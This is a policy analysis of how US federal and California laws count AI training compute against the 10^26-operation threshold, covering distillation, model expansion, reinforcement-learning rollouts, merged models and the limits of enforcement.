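Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model reuse can cut training compute by up to about ten times. Some of their evidence is about model size, such as TinyBERT being 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. But a smaller student is not necessarily as capable, and compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. They also cite reinforcement-learning results, including a kickstarted model that matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. The paper's most direct evidence is a chart showing that the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

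In a controlled study, Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student compute, which grew with the student's size. When they included the teacher's training in the budget, ordinary training always produced the better model. Distillation therefore lowers the student's compute count but not the total compute needed for a single model. They also found that a student gets worse if its teacher is too strong, so a developer can't keep lowering the student's count by using ever larger teachers.

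Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold. It doubted that the saving reached tenfold across a broad set of abilities, and it called the evidence patchy. Savings on a single benchmark can be much larger. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 needed multiple orders of magnitude less pretraining compute.

Some of the largest reported savings apply to only a small part of training. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that its method needed 9 to 30 times less compute than further training on a teacher's text to raise an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60% to 70% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The further training would have taken about 5 × 10^21 operations, including the teacher's. The formula from the previous section gives 1.7 × 10^24 operations for pretraining Qwen3-8B, so even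 the further training would have added only 0.3%.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for any model made by reusing another, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. That now looks too broad, because Hugging Face found distillation widespread in the leading models of 2026. The lower threshold would apply to many of them, including models for which distillation saved little compute. In a common arrangement, a developer trains several copies of one model, each in a different field such as mathematics or coding, and then distils them into a single model of the same size. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was distilled from more than ten such specialists. The developer of such a model could still understate its compute by leaving out what was used to train the specialists.

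The paper's other proposal is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. New York's RAISE Act contained a distillation clause until the legislature deleted it. The proposal is more targeted because it applies only where there is a large teacher. But it would cover a tiny phone model as well as a near-copy of the teacher, which fits badly with the paper's principle that the law should treat equally capable models equally.

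### Whether weaker students belong under the law

A developer could reply that a student is usually less capable than its teacher, so a law about the most advanced models need not cover it. The scores of DeepSeek-R1's students support the claim about capability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. According to Epoch AI, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% and 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9% and 33.8%. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

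In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), however, a student with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A student could match its teacher on this one narrow skill and still be much weaker overall. But for a law about catastrophic risk, one skill may be enough if it is dangerous.

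A model can also be weaker than its teacher and still be dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds can be effective only if the models that developers can train below them remain non-dangerous. A student's ability depends partly on its teacher's, and teachers are improving. In 2025 Alibaba used on-policy distillation to bring a student with 8 billion parameters to 74.4% on AIME, within six points of R1. The developer's reply is therefore a good reason to exempt a particular student after testing it, but a poor reason to exempt all students. The law could instead require developers to evaluate any student trained from a large teacher.

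### Model expansion

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, because some of its parameters are already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of the training compute saved, which range from 20% to 76%. The highest estimate comes from DeiT-B, an image model. The same method saved 59.9% on a small GPT-type language model and 39.2% on BERT. These models are all small by current standards, so the range is weak evidence about savings for training runs near 10^26 operations.

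Expansion can keep a model below the threshold in two ways. First, a developer might train the original model with 4 × 10^25 operations and the expanded one with another 7 × 10^25, but report only the second figure. Adding the two stages together corrects this. Second, a developer might match the ability of a 10^26 model with a true total of 5 × 10^25. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos chart, the expanded models needed about half the usual compute, and training the small starting model used only 1% of the total. In such a case, the count omits almost nothing, because the reduction comes from more efficient training.

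The 2025 study proposes lowering the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. There seems to be little reason for the law to single out this technique, since a better training algorithm or cleaner data can save as much compute, and the study proposes no adjustment for those. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses several of the study's loopholes as part of general algorithmic progress, which regulators could address by revising the threshold for everyone. A special rule for expansion would also give developers a reason to hide how they built a model.

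### Inference in place of training

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. A developer can improve the answers by letting the model reason longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, the gains generally level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. A program can often check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to pick out a correct one.

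None of this changes the training count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US order covered inference. It also describes a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses extra inference to match the ability of one trained with 10^26, but this is an illustration and is not based on new measurements.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into its training equivalent and add it to the total, but their baseline for normal inference is too low. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, they put it at about 10^11 operations per request, which is roughly what a model of that size needs for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore be a thousand times above the baseline, and the model would count as if its training had taken 10^26 operations. A usable rule would first have to define a normal answer. Their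 worked example also wrongly describes a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, when it is four.

The authors expect cost to limit the technique, and a rough calculation supports this for popular products. If an ordinary answer takes 10^14 operations, one with a thousand times more inference takes 10^17. Training the smaller model saves about 10^26 operations, so about a billion such answers would use up the saving. A widely used chatbot would soon reach that number, but a company running the model privately on a few thousand difficult problems would not, nor would a malicious user who needs only a handful of good answers.

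The amount of inference also isn't fixed when the developer classifies the model. One customer can request a single answer while another requests a thousand and chooses among them, so the same model could be below the threshold for the first and above it for the second. A developer that has released the model's parameters may never find out how much inference its users run.

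## Two early designs: the 2023 US executive order and California's SB 1047

Two earlier American designs would have given regulators more to check than the current state laws do. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports on large groups of chips as well as on large models. An early version of California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 would have let a developer exempt a model from most of the bill's duties only if the developer swore to its reasons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and California's governor vetoed the bill, so neither design was fully tested.

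### A threshold for models and another for clusters

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups. Companies that were developing the most capable general models, or showed an intent to, had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who had a large computing cluster, a set of chips linked to work on one job, had to report its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definitions, the model requirements applied above 10^26 training operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The cluster requirements applied to machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second.

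A cluster at that threshold running at full speed takes a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation it takes 29 days, so every cluster the order covered could train a covered model in about a month.

The cluster reports could have served as a check on the model reports, because a cluster's speed limits how much training it can do. Suppose a company reports a cluster with a peak speed of 2 × 10^20 operations a second and no model trained above 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could have performed about 6 × 10^26 operations if it had been running for 90 days, and the department would have good reason to ask what it was used for. If it had opened only ten days ago, it could have performed about 7 × 10^25, and the company's report would probably be right.

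A high total does not by itself show that the company carried out one large training run, because it may have used the chips to answer customers' requests or to train several smaller models. The department would need the cluster's job records to tell the difference. But without the cluster report, it might not know to ask for them.

The cluster check would have missed some large training runs. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, a cluster needs about 101,000 chips to reach the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which at the speed they achieved would take about six months to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 50,000 would take two months, and its owner would not have had to report it. A developer could also have split a run between data centres to keep each cluster below the threshold. The order did not specify which number format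 to use for peak speed, and at the H100's 8-bit peak, about 50,500 chips would have been enough to make a cluster reportable.

Many developers rent their chips. The cluster's owner would then have filed the report, and the order did not require the report to name customers. A separate provision dealt only with cloud companies' foreign customers. The check would therefore have worked best for a developer that owned its cluster.

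### What the Commerce Department proposed to ask

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a company to notify BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations a second, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

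The rule would have linked the two thresholds in practice. BIS would have sent questions to every company that gave notice, and those questions had to cover any training of advanced general models. A company that reported only a cluster would therefore still have had to answer questions about what it was training.

The rule also came close to requiring companies to file negative determinations. In each of the seven quarters after giving notice, a company with nothing to report would have had to confirm that in writing. These statements would have been useful when a developer's first model was above 10^26 and its next was just below. But a company that never gave notice would have filed nothing, like an uncovered developer under the state laws today.

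BIS had stronger powers over such a company than the states have now. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information needed for national defence. The act allows the government to inspect the records and premises of "any person" where necessary, and to take sworn testimony. If the courts had accepted this use of the act, BIS could have asked a company for its training records without first proving that its model was above the threshold.

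Companies and advocacy groups disagreed about how often companies should report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for yearly ones. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted BIS to base the interval on the typical length of large training runs and to track how accurately companies predicted their next six months. MIRI's approach fits the purpose better. A cluster at the threshold could start and finish a covered run between two quarterly notices, so BIS would often rely on the company's forecast. Yearly notices with the same six-month forecast would have left half of each year without advance notice.

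The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. BIS dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so linked sites could have counted together, but it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second. It also applied the duty to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, whereas the order had also covered possessing one. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, said it was unclear what a company had to report about a cluster it had already reported and still operated. It asked that companies be allowed to confirm only that the cluster was still running. If possession alone did not count, a company could have stopped filing after seven quarters and later used the same cluster for a covered run. BIS would then have depended on the company to report the run.

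The proposal only partly settled whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. The order applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations and, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. BIS defined training to include both pretraining and fine-tuning, but its threshold applied to a "training run", and it did not say whether the two stages of one model formed a single run. In the previous section's example, the developer used 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. It would have had to notify BIS only if the two stages were one run.

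CCIA also found the definition of a training run unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that did not count. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, noted that developers had several ways of calculating compute and asked for baseline consistency. BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations; counting the pair as one would have halved a developer's total.

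Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, proposed two further checks, a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies. The registry could have exposed a cluster that its owner had not reported. Employees might have known about things that no hardware record shows, such as a decision to count one training run as two.

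BIS had not finalized the rule when the president revoked the order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now marks as defunct. A federal order of June 2026 takes the decision about coverage away from developers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, government agencies assess models' cyber capabilities through a classified process and designate some as "covered frontier models". This avoids disputes about counting operations. But developers take part voluntarily, and an agency can hardly test an unreleased model that its developer does not share.

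### SB 1047's limited duty exemption

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to protect those models from theft, follow a written safety protocol and be able to shut the models down. Under the early drafts, a developer could have avoided most of these duties by determining that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". A developer claiming the exemption would have accepted that its model was above the compute threshold but denied that it was dangerous.

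The June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) set out the conditions. Before training began, the developer had to be able to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and consider how people might modify the model after training. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to take account of industry best practice and guidance from the state and the federal standards agency.

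A developer could qualify for the exemption if its new model was no more capable in general than a below-threshold model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than another exempt model. Comparison with an exempt model was risky because one mistaken exemption could have supported others.

The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology. The developer would have had to send the division a certification, made under penalty of perjury, that gave the basis for the determination. A developer that did not claim the exemption in advance could have complied with the ordinary duties during training, tested the finished model and claimed it then. It would have had to submit its test methods and results.

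Under the draft, a developer that made a good-faith error would have remained in compliance if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. The deadline looks too short, since users and researchers may find a dangerous ability months after training ends. A developer that learned of its error after the deadline would have had a reason not to report it.

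A developer that relied on an unreasonable exemption would have remained subject to all the duties. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. The draft treated a risk as foreseeable if a standards body or another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. The state could therefore have contested an exemption using other companies' findings as well as the developer's own records.

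The current state laws lack this kind of record, in which a developer that considers itself exempt gives its reasons in a dated statement. But developers would have filed one only for models they had already placed above 10^26. A developer that calculated 9 × 10^25 would have filed nothing, even if its count had left out a whole stage of training.

### Why the legislature removed the exemption

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), recommended deleting the exemption, and the final bill did not include it. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the exemption a "catch-22" because a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but could not train the model before deciding.

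The Chamber had found a real difficulty but overstated it, because developers did not have to claim the exemption before training. In April the California Legislature had amended the bill to authorise developers to make the determination instead of requiring them to, and the June draft allowed them to make it after training. The draft did make an early claim hard to support, except for a model that clearly resembled an existing one.

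The committee also argued that the bill treated models above the threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. The exemption would have written into law a different view of the threshold's purpose, Heim and Koessler's, in which compute is only a first filter. The exemption's weakness was that developers would have evaluated their own models after that filter. An outside evaluator could have done this instead. The committee did want outside auditors, but only to check that developers already covered were complying.

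The committee closed another gap at the same time. The June draft exempted "derivative" models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A developer could have trained a model, copied it to other hardware and treated the copy as exempt.

### The $100 million test

An earlier draft also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have included some distilled models, but it would have been hard to apply. The committee noted that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that compute, so developers would have been comparing their plans with a model that did not yet exist.

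By June the legislature had replaced this test with one based on cost. The final bill, passed in August 2024, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The cost was to be calculated from average cloud prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A developer that owned its chips would also have used these prices rather than its actual spending.

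Suppose a model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations on H100 chips, each achieving 400 trillion operations a second as Meta's did:

1.2 × 10^26 ÷ (400 trillion × 3,600) ≈ 83 million chip-hours

The model's training cost reaches $100 million at a price of $1.20 per chip-hour. The bill did not say whether to assume a realistic speed or the chips' rated speed. At the rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the same training takes only 34 million chip-hours.

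| Assumed price per chip-hour | Cost at the achieved speed | Cost at the rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | $92 million | $37 million |
| $1.50 | $125 million | $51 million |
| $2.00 | $167 million | $67 million |
| $3.00 | $250 million | $101 million |

A developer would struggle to defend the rated speed as reasonable, because no customer gets that much work out of a rented chip. The price is more open to argument, because cloud companies charge less for long contracts than for short ones, the price per operation differs between chips, and the bill did not specify which prices to average. If a developer had chosen $1.10 when $1.50 was equally defensible, its model would have fallen outside the law. The attorney general could have overturned that determination only by showing that the assessment was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that another figure was better.

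Cloud prices are largely public, which gave the cost test one advantage for outsiders: a regulator with the number of chip-hours could have redone the rest of the calculation itself.

Falling prices would also have raised the threshold over time. Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate implies that 10^26 operations would initially have cost about $100 million, so the two tests began at nearly the same point. If the price per operation halved, a model would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. A state agency could have changed the compute figures from 2027 but, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, not the dollar amounts, which would have risen each year with inflation. The law would have covered fewer models of a given size while better algorithms made models of that size more capable.

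### The fine-tuning line

Under the June draft, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the compute used to train the original model. To apply that percentage, the company doing the fine-tuning had to know the original total, so the draft also required developers that made fine-tuning possible to supply enough information to work it out. The final bill used fixed amounts instead. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and made the company that did the fine-tuning its developer. That company could count its own operations, but would still have needed to know whether the original model was covered.

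The committee doubted that 3 × 10^25 operations was the right figure, because the original developer would remain responsible for copies modified with fewer. It compared the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 with the roughly 200,000 that OpenAI says are enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. The first figure is about 65 million times the second. A change in behaviour does not necessarily give a model a dangerous new ability, but small amounts of training can also remove safeguards.

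The final text of SB 1047 listed a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out nearly all fine-tuning, including the inexpensive kind that worried the committee.

A developer could also have avoided coverage by starting from a smaller model. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, fine-tuning counted only if the original model was already covered. A company could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25 and argued that the model had never crossed the threshold, though the total was 1.8 × 10^26.

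By August, amendments had also removed the bill's criminal penalty for lying in a certification. According to the summary, courts could impose fines for most violations only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that wrongly decided its model had cost $95 million would therefore usually have faced no fine without such harm or threat, though the attorney general could still have asked a court to order it to comply.

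### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not they were deployed in high-risk settings.

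Newsom did not say in his message who would calculate the compute or the cost. His point about small models was a fair criticism of a single compute threshold. The executive order had partly addressed it by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and imposed lighter duties.

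## California's SB 53: which training stages count towards 10^26

Under SB 53, the developer adds up the operations from every stage of a model's training and compares the total with 10^26. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, reads the threshold this way, as do the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning and no test of computing cost. But the statute doesn't define the stages, so a model near the threshold can fall on either side depending on what the developer includes in each.

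### The wording of the definition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". This total must include compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." the developer makes to an earlier model.

Because integer operations count, a developer can't lower its total by training with integer instead of floating-point arithmetic. The definition doesn't specify how to count a multiplication followed by an addition, which the proposed federal rule of 2024 counted as two operations. A developer might count them as one, but a court would probably reject a method that nobody else in the industry uses.

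The word "material" is also undefined. It may apply only to the "other" modifications, in which case every round of fine-tuning counts, however small. A developer could argue that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are examples of material modifications, and that minor rounds therefore do not count. The word "any" favours the first reading. The difference seldom matters, because minor rounds add little compute.

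A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," such a model and who has used, or "intends to use," enough compute to cross the threshold. The law can therefore apply from the first day of training. Suppose two companies each use 5 × 10^25 operations a month to train a model. One plans to train for three months, reaching 1.5 × 10^26, and becomes a frontier developer at the start. The other plans to stop after six weeks, at 7.5 × 10^25, and becomes one only if it decides to exceed 10^26. Their chips do identical work in the first month, so a regulator could distinguish the companies only by their plans, budgets and chip reservations.

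If the first company gives up after a month, it is unclear whether it counts as a frontier developer. It began training with the required intention, but none of its own models met the definition of a frontier model. This matters little unless the company releases the unfinished model or uses it internally.

### Rollouts in a staged training run

The most important gap concerns reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at problems, called rollouts. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, but developers often generate far more rollouts than they train on. For example, if the model solves a problem in every attempt or in none, the developer may discard all the attempts because their scores don't show which were better.

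A hypothetical model has 300 billion active parameters. Its developer pretrains it on 40 trillion tokens, uses it to generate 30 trillion tokens of rollouts, and then trains it on 10 trillion of those tokens.

| Work | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 300 billion × 40 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Training on selected rollouts | 6 × 300 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
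| Total without generating rollouts | | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating all the rollouts | 2 × 300 billion × 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Total with generating rollouts | | 1.08 × 10^26 |

The model is 10% below the threshold on one reading and 8% above it on the other, so the developer and the attorney general could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the law applies.

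The developer would argue that operations count only if the model was "trained using" them, and that generating text does not train anything. Generating text during training takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer, and neither changes the model's parameters. The attorney general would reply that the total includes computing for reinforcement learning, which can't take place without this generated text (the "rollouts").

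The attorney general has the better argument. In pretraining, the forward and backward passes don't change any parameters either, because the software adjusts them only afterwards, yet everyone counts both passes. Counting only the operations that directly adjust parameters would exclude most of the pretraining total too. Still, no court has decided the point, and a developer could hold the narrower view in good faith.

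Other computation in reinforcement learning raises the same question. The developer might use a second model, with 50 billion parameters, to score all 30 trillion tokens, which would take about 3 × 10^24 operations. Some methods also run a fixed copy of the original model on the training tokens, to stop the new version from drifting too far from it. That would add 6 × 10^24 operations. If the developer included both but left out the rollouts, its total would be 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold, compared with 1.17 × 10^26 if it included everything.

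To check the developer's answer, a regulator would need to know how many tokens the model generated as well as how many it trained on. In this example, the model crosses 10^26 after generating about 17 trillion tokens, a little over half the total. Chip-hours alone could mislead, because chips usually achieve much lower utilisation when generating text than when training. If utilisation was 40% in training and 10% in generation, the rollouts took as many chip-hours as all of pretraining. A regulator who assumed 40% throughout would calculate 1.62 × 10^26, 50% more than the true figure.

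### Synthetic data

The developer could do nearly the same work outside reinforcement learning. It could have a saved copy of the model write the 30 trillion tokens in advance, select the best 10 trillion, and fine-tune the model on them as an ordinary dataset. The model might learn less, because an older version of it would have written the tokens, but the number of operations would be the same. Meta selected example answers for Llama 3.1 in a similar way, on a far smaller scale.

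The developer would then have a stronger argument for excluding the computing used to generate the text. Computing "for" fine-tuning most naturally means the training itself, and preparing a dataset is a separate job that a developer might do months earlier or pay someone else to do. Synthetic text for pretraining is even further from the statute's wording, which mentions only the "original training run". So the 1.8 × 10^25 operations probably count if the model generates the text during reinforcement learning, and probably don't if it generates the text beforehand. A developer could therefore choose to generate the text beforehand to help it stay below the threshold.

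An amendment could remove this incentive by counting the operations that the developer uses to generate any text for training a particular model. It would also need a rule for text that the developer uses to train several models, since otherwise the same operations would count in full towards each.

### Abandoned runs, shared bases and merged models

The definition refers to a single original training run. A developer can therefore reasonably leave out failed runs and small experiments if it discarded the resulting parameters.

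The count is less clear when a developer discards only part of a run. Suppose it trains a model to 5 × 10^25 operations, finds a fault in the data, goes back to a copy saved at 3 × 10^25, and trains for another 6 × 10^25. The finished model results from 9 × 10^25 operations, but the chips performed 1.1 × 10^26. On a literal reading, computing "for" the run includes the discarded part. The law's purpose favours the lower figure, because the discarded training added nothing to what the model can do.

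Sibling models, which share a base, are easier to classify. A developer might pretrain a base with 8 × 10^25 operations, then train one copy on code and another on biology, using 1.5 × 10^25 for each. The developer has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, which is over the threshold. But the threshold applies to each model separately, and each took only 9.5 × 10^25 including the base, so neither is a frontier model. That seems right, since neither has benefited from all the training.

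The developer could then merge the siblings by averaging their parameters, which requires almost no compute and sometimes preserves much of what each has learned. The definition assumes that a modified model has one predecessor, but the merged model has two. If the developer treats the merged model as a modification of the coding model, the total is still about 9.5 × 10^25. Adding both siblings' totals gives 1.9 × 10^26, but this counts the base model's compute twice. Counting each contributing operation once gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is the most accurate measure of the training behind the merged model. This total is above the threshold, so a developer could unknowingly cross it by averaging parameters for a few minutes.

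The wording is hardest to apply when one company builds on another's model. Curl asked, as described earlier, whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the original pretraining. The question is harder to answer because the statute defines "frontier model" and "frontier developer" differently. Suppose one company releases a base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The resulting model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But neither company has itself used more than 10^26, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report on the model.

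A court could avoid that result by attributing the whole total to the second company. But under that rule, any start-up that spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would also be a frontier developer. The legislature's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is a good reason to reject the rule. However, the act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a gap for jointly trained models doesn't serve them. The legislature could settle this by attributing the base model's compute only to companies that add a large fraction of that amount themselves, as the European Commission does with its one-third test for modified models.

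### What the attorney general can do

SB 53 does not require a developer to tell California whether a model is covered. It also gives the state no special power to inspect training records and does not require developers to keep them. Its only retention rule is that a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. To challenge a developer's decision that a model is not covered, the attorney general would have to obtain the evidence under other laws and then prove in court that the model crossed the threshold.

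Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less still has to publish a short report with each release, but it isn't liable for these penalties if it fails to. The act leaves remedies under other laws in place, so the attorney general might try suing under California's general law against unfair business practices.

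Suppose the developer in the staged example is large enough for the full duties, wrongly leaves its rollouts out of its compute total, and releases two versions of the model. It has then failed to publish a safety framework and two transparency reports. If each missing document is one violation, the maximum fine is $3 million, less than 0.6% of the developer's annual revenue. The act does not specify whether a continuing failure counts as a new violation each day or each month. Bad publicity would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

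The act's exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances applies only to its ban on false statements. A developer that reasonably excluded rollouts from its compute total, but later lost the argument in court, would still have violated the act by failing to publish the required documents. It could ask for a low penalty on the ground that the violation was not severe.

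### Whether a false compute figure is illegal

The ban may not apply to statements about compute. It covers materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a frontier developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk. The sentence "we trained this model with 9 × 10^25 operations" is, on its face, about neither. A company could publish a figure it knew to be false and argue that it had described only the size of a training run.

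The attorney general's argument would be stronger if the company wrote that its model was too small to pose a catastrophic risk, knowing the figure was wrong, because that statement would be about risk. Giving the false figure might also be enough if the company used it to explain why it had not assessed a model for catastrophic risk. The company would then arguably be misleading people about how it managed that risk.

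Under the ban, large frontier developers also may not make false statements about complying with their own frameworks. This could matter when a company has accepted that one model is covered but denies that its next one is. If its framework promises safety tests for every model above 10^26 operations, a false compute figure could conceal a broken promise. The attorney general could then rely on the framework as well as the statute. The ban covers only frontier developers, so it is of little use against a company with no other model above the threshold.

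### Employees as a source of evidence

The engineers who ran the training are the people most likely to know that a count is wrong. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation to the attorney general, but defines the term as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs, or an accountant who pays for the chips, may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility, and the Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes.

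California's general whistleblower law still protects these employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for people outside its own definition. The general law may be the better protection in a dispute over coverage, because it requires only a reasonable belief. SB 53's rule applies only to frontier developers, so it would protect an engineer only if the model really was above the threshold.

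### The case for and against relying on developers

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the Assembly committee. The final law places duties only on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 1047 also placed some on companies that supply computing power. Those companies would have been a second source of records.

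Supporters can answer that systematic checks matter less when a law applies to so few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law reaches "only a handful of actors". The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26. The best-known developers could hardly deny being covered, because they already publish safety frameworks, and journalists and researchers examine each of their releases.

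This works well for identifying which companies the law covers, but less well for identifying which models, because a developer makes a new determination for each one. A company that has published a full report on its largest model can decide that its next model needs no report because training it took 9 × 10^25 operations, excluding rollouts. People would already know that the law covers the company, but not how it counted. Newcomers are also a problem, because the public knows less about their training. Brookings also mentions a worry that the threshold creates a "regulatory cliff", where a company's duties change sharply at a single number. A company close to the threshold has the most reason to choose the lower count.

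### The yearly review of the definitions

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. No agency can therefore issue a binding rule on whether rollouts count, so the answer has to come from a court or an amendment.

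The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes. Its instructions could lead it to recommend raising or lowering the threshold. "Frontier model" is supposed to refer to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the leading models come to use 10^27 operations, a model at 1.1 × 10^26 will no longer be at the frontier, which would support a higher threshold even though the model will be no less dangerous. The gains in algorithmic efficiency that worry the Reason Foundation would instead justify a lower one.

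Excluding rollouts would make the count simpler and easier for outsiders to check, since developers that publish any figures are more likely to give the number of pretraining tokens than the number of tokens generated in reinforcement learning. But it would also leave out a growing part of the computation. Including rollouts would measure that part better but make the total depend on internal records. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 2026 but told contributors not to include confidential or proprietary information, so it is unlikely to have learned from them how much compute developers use for rollouts.

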